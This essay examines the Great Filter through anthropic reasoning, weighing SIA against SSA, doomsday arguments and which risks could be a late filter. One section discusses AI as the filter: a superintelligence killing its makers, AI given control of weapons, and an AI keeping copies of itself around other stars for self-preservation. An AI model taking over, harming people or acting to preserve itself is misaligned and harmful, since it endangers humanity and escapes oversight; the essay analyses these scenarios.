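Bostrom argues that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth, the one planet we have studied closely, doesn't show that it evolves on many planets, because of an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on a large share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion, all observers will find that it evolved on their own planet. As long as there are enough planets for intelligence to evolve on a few, we can't infer from our own existence how common it is.

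Grace (2010) reaches a different conclusion in *SIA doomsday* by using the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers in your situation. The main rival to SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in some reference class.

A coin toss shows the difference between SIA and SSA. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people are created in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under SIA, you should think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Under SSA, you should stay at even odds, because somebody would have woken up either way. Then you learn that your room number is 10 or lower, which was certain on heads but had only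 a 1% chance on tails. You should now return to even odds under SIA, but be about 99% confident in heads under SSA.

The second half of the example resembles the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in human history suggests there won't be vastly more people after us. Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks that argument. Grace showed that SIA combined with the Great Filter leads to another doomsday argument.

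Her diagram has three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonization in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three planets do in the third, so three of the five civilizations like ours are in the world where the filter is still ahead. If the worlds were equally likely to begin with, SIA gives the third world a probability of 3/5. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson accepted the argument and wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of existential risk.

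With realistic numbers the shift is far larger than in the diagram. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, supposes that a given star has a one in 10¹⁰ chance of producing an expanding civilization. The chance of reaching our stage could be anything from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, with each power of ten equally likely. SIA multiplies the probability of each value by the number of civilizations like ours it would produce, which gives these results:

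| Chance of reaching our stage | Chance of expanding from there | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 9% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 0.9% |
| Below 0.001 | Above 10⁻⁷ | 70% | 0.1% |

Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) would learn little from finding a microbe on Mars. Under SIA, their own existence already almost rules out the possibility that life hardly ever starts, because so few observers would exist if that were true. They therefore already have the bad news that Bostrom would take from the discovery.

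SSA's answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only civilizations at our stage, each of Grace's three worlds has some, so each keeps its probability of 1/3, and a discovery on Mars matters as much as before. If the class also includes the enormous populations that would follow expansion, finding ourselves before any expansion is like finding a low room number and is evidence against a large future. In a longer study, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, Grace compares three such rules and finds that all three imply a greater risk of extinction than we would otherwise think, though SSA gives different results for some parameters.

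The LessWrong post *sia wont doom you*, whose author at first accepted Grace's argument, objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and the number of civilizations that have passed a filter depends on how long they have had. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, include the date and get a similar result. In their model, γ is the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, q is the fraction that go on to expand, and v is the speed of expansion. Civilizations like ours can arise only where no wave of expansion has arrived, so their number is proportional to γ·exp(−γqv³s), where s depends on the history of the universe. If each power of ten for γ is equally likely, summing over γ leaves a weight proportional to 1/(qv³).

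SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each q by q, and of each v by v³. If you gave equal odds to half of civilizations expanding and to one in two hundred, you would then be 99% confident of the lower figure. Equal odds on top speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 of light speed would become 99.9% confidence in the slower one. A low q need not mean extinction, since Olson and Ord also count civilizations that choose to stay at home as non-expanding. They point out that a survey of distant galaxies that found no expanding civilizations would partly restore the probability of higher speeds, and that developing the technology to expand would partly restore the estimate of q.

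It is strange to infer the top speed of spacecraft from your own existence. In Bostrom's well-known example of the same problem, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Many people take this as a reason to reject SIA.

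Shulman and Xu raise a different difficulty, which applies even if SIA is correct. A civilization that had spread between galaxies could simulate far more people in our apparent situation than young civilizations could ever produce naturally. If it created a trillion times as many, SIA would favour expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one. Doubts about whether simulated people would be conscious hardly weaken this result, because with numbers this large, even a small chance that they would be is enough. We would then conclude that we are probably simulated, without a strong view about where the filter lies in the world outside the simulation.

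Xu does not endorse SIA, and the reply is best read as a test of how much SIA's supporters will accept. If they use SIA to conclude that the filter is late, they need a reason not to accept the simulation conclusion too. People who reject SIA can return to their earlier probabilities, though the discovery of a microbe on Mars could still make those worse.

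## What a filter ahead would mean for human survival

If most of the Great Filter lies ahead, nearly every civilization that reaches our stage fails to become visible, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that we would be luckier than the rest. Even a small remaining part would leave us with poor chances. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) notes that we can see more than 10²⁰ old stars and that none has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so the whole filter spans more than twenty powers of ten. If a tenth of those powers still lies ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonization is below 1%.

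A civilization could fail to expand into space without dying out. Its people might, for example, always prevent a wave of colonization from starting. Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction, so being forever unable to leave the home planet might count as one even if people lived comfortably.

### Which dangers could empty the sky

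Bostrom's test for a late filter is that virtually every sufficiently advanced civilization must eventually face the danger, and facing it must almost always end in existential catastrophe. This is a much stricter test than whether something could kill us. Suppose a million civilizations near enough for us to notice their descendants have reached our stage. A danger that destroyed 99.9% of them would still leave a thousand, any of which could spread widely enough for us to see.

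Asteroids and supervolcanoes don't qualify as the filter because they strike at random, and most civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra estimate that impacts on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs happen roughly once every 100 million years. A civilization that needed 10,000 years to spread beyond its planet would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of suffering one first. Objects a kilometre across hit about every 100,000 years and might kill a quarter of the world's population, but the survivors could rebuild.

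Collapses that a civilization can recover from, like those of Rome and the Maya, don't explain the filter either. A delay of a thousand years hardly matters when some planets are billions of years older than ours. Bostrom points out that a species could fail a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), which discusses a profile of him in Aeon magazine, reports that he regards even a 100,000-year recovery as little more than a pause.

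Nuclear war does better on the first part of the test, since any civilization that learns enough physics will probably discover nuclear weapons. But the war would have to happen in almost every such civilization and either kill everyone or leave survivors who never rebuild. Bostrom's list of existential risks specifies a war fought with stockpiles much greater than today's. Humans have avoided nuclear war for about eighty years, but this is weak evidence that it is unlikely, because only survivors could observe such a record.

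A danger that is small in any one year can still pass the second part if it persists. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) models this using E, the number of people or groups able to end their civilization, and P, the chance that any given one of them does so in a year. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and half of all civilizations are gone after about 0.7/(EP) years. As a rough guide to E, Sotos counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one in a hundred million chance per year of ending their civilization, the median survival time would be just under 400 years. After twenty times that long, or nearly 8,000 years, about one civilization in a million would remain.

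Sotos also has a good argument that every intelligent species would discover biotechnology. Anything that evolves passes on instructions that sometimes go wrong, and an intelligent species will want to repair them. The knowledge needed to cure a genetic disease also makes it easier to create one.

The model is weak because it gives every civilization the same E and P. If one in a million found a reliable defence against engineered diseases, those civilizations would survive indefinitely, and the fraction getting through the filter could never fall below one in a million. The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds and that nobody settles a second planet while the risk accumulates.

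Bostrom thinks the most likely late filter is some technology, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet. It would be most effective if it looked harmless, because some civilizations would avoid a danger they could foresee. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would be an especially clear example, since it should have the same result everywhere. But we have no evidence that such an experiment exists, and an unknown technology fits the role mainly because we can give it whatever properties a late filter needs.

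Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a much more gradual filter, population decline. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. Dougan projects a long-term rate of 1.35, which would bring humanity below 10,000 people around the year 3000. He expects alien populations to decline too, because any species that builds a civilization will probably have few predators, save most of its infants, invent contraception and become rich enough to prefer other things to raising children.

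This might happen to many civilizations, but it is hard to see how it could happen to nearly all of them, because the low rate would have to hold in every community for centuries. A single community of a million people that grew by 1% a year would reach a billion in about 700 years, and its descendants would inherit whatever customs or dispositions had kept it growing. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has reversed a falling trend, but that record covers only a few generations.

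A shrinking civilization could also launch self-copying probes before it died out. Dougan thinks machines will never become conscious and will stop working once nobody needs them, and he cites the absence of machines in the sky as support. But a probe doesn't need to be conscious to follow instructions, and the sky would look just as empty if hardly any species able to build one had evolved.

### Artificial intelligence as the filter

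Bostrom also lists superintelligent AI with destructive goals as a possible filter. Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI could explain why we haven't detected other civilizations. Progress in AI depends mostly on computing, while settling other planets requires a great deal of energy and equipment that can withstand harsh conditions. Civilizations will therefore tend to build superintelligence before they settle a second planet. Before superintelligence arrives, rival groups may give AI control of weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war. Afterwards, a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus.

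Garrett estimates that a civilization broadcasts for only 100 to 200 years before this happens. With optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, the number of civilizations broadcasting in our galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, or one or two. That would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

AI destroying its makers doesn't explain why no aliens have reached us. Garrett's formula assumes that 0.01 new technical civilizations appear in our galaxy per year, or one per century. At that rate, 50 million would have appeared over five billion years. If AI usually outlives its makers, there would have been tens of millions of superintelligences here, and only one of them needed to expand to reach us.

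Katja Grace made the basic objection in 2010. If an AI grew explosively and reshaped everything it could reach, then our star would have passed the whole Great Filter, as *SIA says AI is no big threat* puts it. Anyone who had built such an AI early enough and close enough would already have changed our surroundings. So if an AI of this kind lies in our future, the filter must lie in our past. (Someone who uses the self-indication assumption to conclude that the filter is late should therefore think such an AI less likely, hence the title.)

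AI could cause an existential catastrophe for us without being a Great Filter, because a superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth and then colonize the galaxy. We see no sign of such AIs elsewhere, which is evidence that they have rarely appeared, but we can't infer from this what the first one built on Earth would do.

Garrett's proposal could still work if the AI also dies or never spreads into space. He suggests that a calamity could end both the biological civilization and its machines. A nuclear war might do this if the machines still depended on human factories and power stations. A superintelligence that had wiped out its makers would be harder to destroy, and Garrett himself writes that a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to space travel.

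Sergey Popov has recently defended the second possibility. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), he argues that civilizations will hand more of their big decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on your goals. An AI that wanted to preserve itself, or its makers' knowledge, would have a good reason to keep copies around other stars. Sending a 10 kg probe at a hundredth of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. For Popov's argument to explain the filter, nearly every AI would have to choose not to send probes, even though each one takes so little energy.

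However, Ivliev expects the probes to be small and quiet, which weakens both Grace's reply and Garrett's proposal. If AIs spread without leaving marks we would notice, the sky could look empty even though many of them had survived.

Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra call the implications of Garrett's argument "less clear-cut" than the danger to humans. They say that many researchers expect any aliens we meet to be artificial, and that whether superintelligences would destroy themselves or one another is more speculative. They also discuss "deadly probes", stealthy self-copying machines that destroy young civilizations. With such probes, an AI could expand while the sky still looked empty, but the machines would have to stay hidden while destroying every other young civilization. They suggest that finding signs of superintelligence without signs of biological life might point to a late filter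 like Garrett's. That would be alarming evidence about what happens to the makers of AI, but any AI we could detect from Earth would itself have passed through the Great Filter.

### Whether the warning can be used

In August 1996, Hanson suggested that humanity might take extra care of its ecosystems in case the filter lies ahead, even if this substantially slowed economic growth. Bostrom asked why this would help. He argued that if we could find a solution and persuade people to adopt it, some of the millions of similar civilizations would surely have done so too, and he saw no obvious reason why we should "outwit doom when everybody else failed". He wrote that perhaps we should try something so absurd that nobody else would have thought of it, such as chopping off every newborn's right arm.

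Hanson answered that it depends on how much of the filter remains. He accepted that we might be able to do little even if we understood the problem, but added that "hard times are no reason to give up". He was not persuaded about the arms.

Carl Shulman stated the problem more sharply in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012). It opens with a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had an appointment with him all along. If almost every civilization like ours fails, then almost none adopts a strategy that works, so our adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it won't work. To expect success, we would have to be very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting it, and knowing about the Great Filter is not unusual enough.

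Suppose a million civilizations reach our stage and one succeeds. If half of them build refuges where a small group could survive a disaster, refuges save at most one of those 500,000 civilizations. Refuges might still double a civilization's chances, as Shulman allows, but those chances would remain close to zero.

This is awkward for Hanson because refuges are an obvious idea, and he wrote in *Very Bad News* that Grace's argument had made him far more eager to improve them. The best argument for building refuges is that we don't know the filter is ahead of us. Suppose they would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% if the filter is behind us, and would do nothing if it is ahead. Refuges would then raise our overall chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points if you give a filter ahead a 10% chance, but by only 2.5 points if you give it a 50% chance.

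In this example, discovering life on Mars would weaken the case for refuges because it would make the hopeless situation more likely. Hanson's reaction makes more sense for someone who had thought extinction very unlikely and so had seen little need for a refuge. It also makes more sense if the filter ahead is weak enough for preparation to matter.

### Whether a late filter is worse news

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, made a different argument against Bostrom and Hanson in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010). Dai uses two stories about Omega, a being that can predict your decisions, to ask which filter you would choose.

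In the first story, Omega will toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. The toss can happen one minute from now or in five years. You decide which on the last day before the five years are up, but Omega predicts your choice and acts on it now. Today you should want the later toss, because it gives everyone at least five more years. Dai argues that your future self should choose it too, or you would be inconsistent over time.

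In the second story, Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether you would press a certain button, and tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, the device does nothing. If it landed heads and Omega predicted you would press the button, the device destroys the Earth right after you press it. If it landed heads and Omega predicted you wouldn't, the device destroyed the Earth a million years ago.

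Not pressing looks safe, since the Earth evidently survived. But if you are someone who doesn't press, there was a 50% chance that human history would never happen. Dai thinks the second choice has the same structure as the first, so you should press. Dai argues that if we would choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to call a late filter bad news.

Hanson agreed in the comments that late filters are better from a "God-view". But people who know they exist have already passed the early filters, so learning that the biggest ones are still ahead is discouraging for them. He mostly wanted information that would help him make choices for himself and his descendants, given what he already knew.

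Dai and Hanson are comparing different things. Suppose exactly one of a thousand planets will produce an expanding civilization. With an early filter, only that planet reaches our stage, and it goes on to expand. With a late filter, all thousand reach our stage and 999 then fail. Dai compares the two scenarios as wholes, and the second contains 999 more civilizations, each with its own history. Hanson asks how likely a civilization at our stage is to expand, which is certain in the first scenario and one in a thousand in the second. Bostrom's hope for a lifeless Mars is about our own prospects, so Dai's choice between the scenarios doesn't refute it.

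They disagree less about what to do. Dai suggests treating your decision as one made by every copy of you across all universes. Spending on protection against late filters would help the copies who face one and waste resources for those who don't. Since there are more copies in universes with late filters, Dai thinks Hanson's spending could be justified. But those are also the universes where Shulman expects protection to fail, so the number of copies isn't enough to decide whether the spending is worthwhile.

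### The silence and direct estimates of risk

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom treated the Fermi paradox as one of several indirect ways to judge humanity's chances. An indirect estimate is based on evidence about the total risk, which could include dangers nobody has thought of, rather than on an assessment of each danger in turn. Considering all the evidence, Bostrom concluded that it would be a mistake to put the chance of existential catastrophe below 25%.

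In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, estimates the dangers one by one and puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. That is a strong reason to act whatever we find on Mars, but the risk is far too small to be a Great Filter, because five out of six civilizations facing it would get through the century. If the risk stayed the same, it would take about 7,600 years to reduce the survivors to one in a million. Anyone who accepts Ord's figure and expects the danger to pass within a few centuries should think that most of the filter is behind us.

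Bostrom still held his view about life on Mars in 2013, when NASA's Curiosity rover was exploring the planet. In the Aeon profile that Centauri Dreams quotes, he told the writer Ross Andersen that discovering any life that didn't originate on Earth would make a late filter more likely. This claim is looser than the one in the essay, which specifies life that evolved independently.
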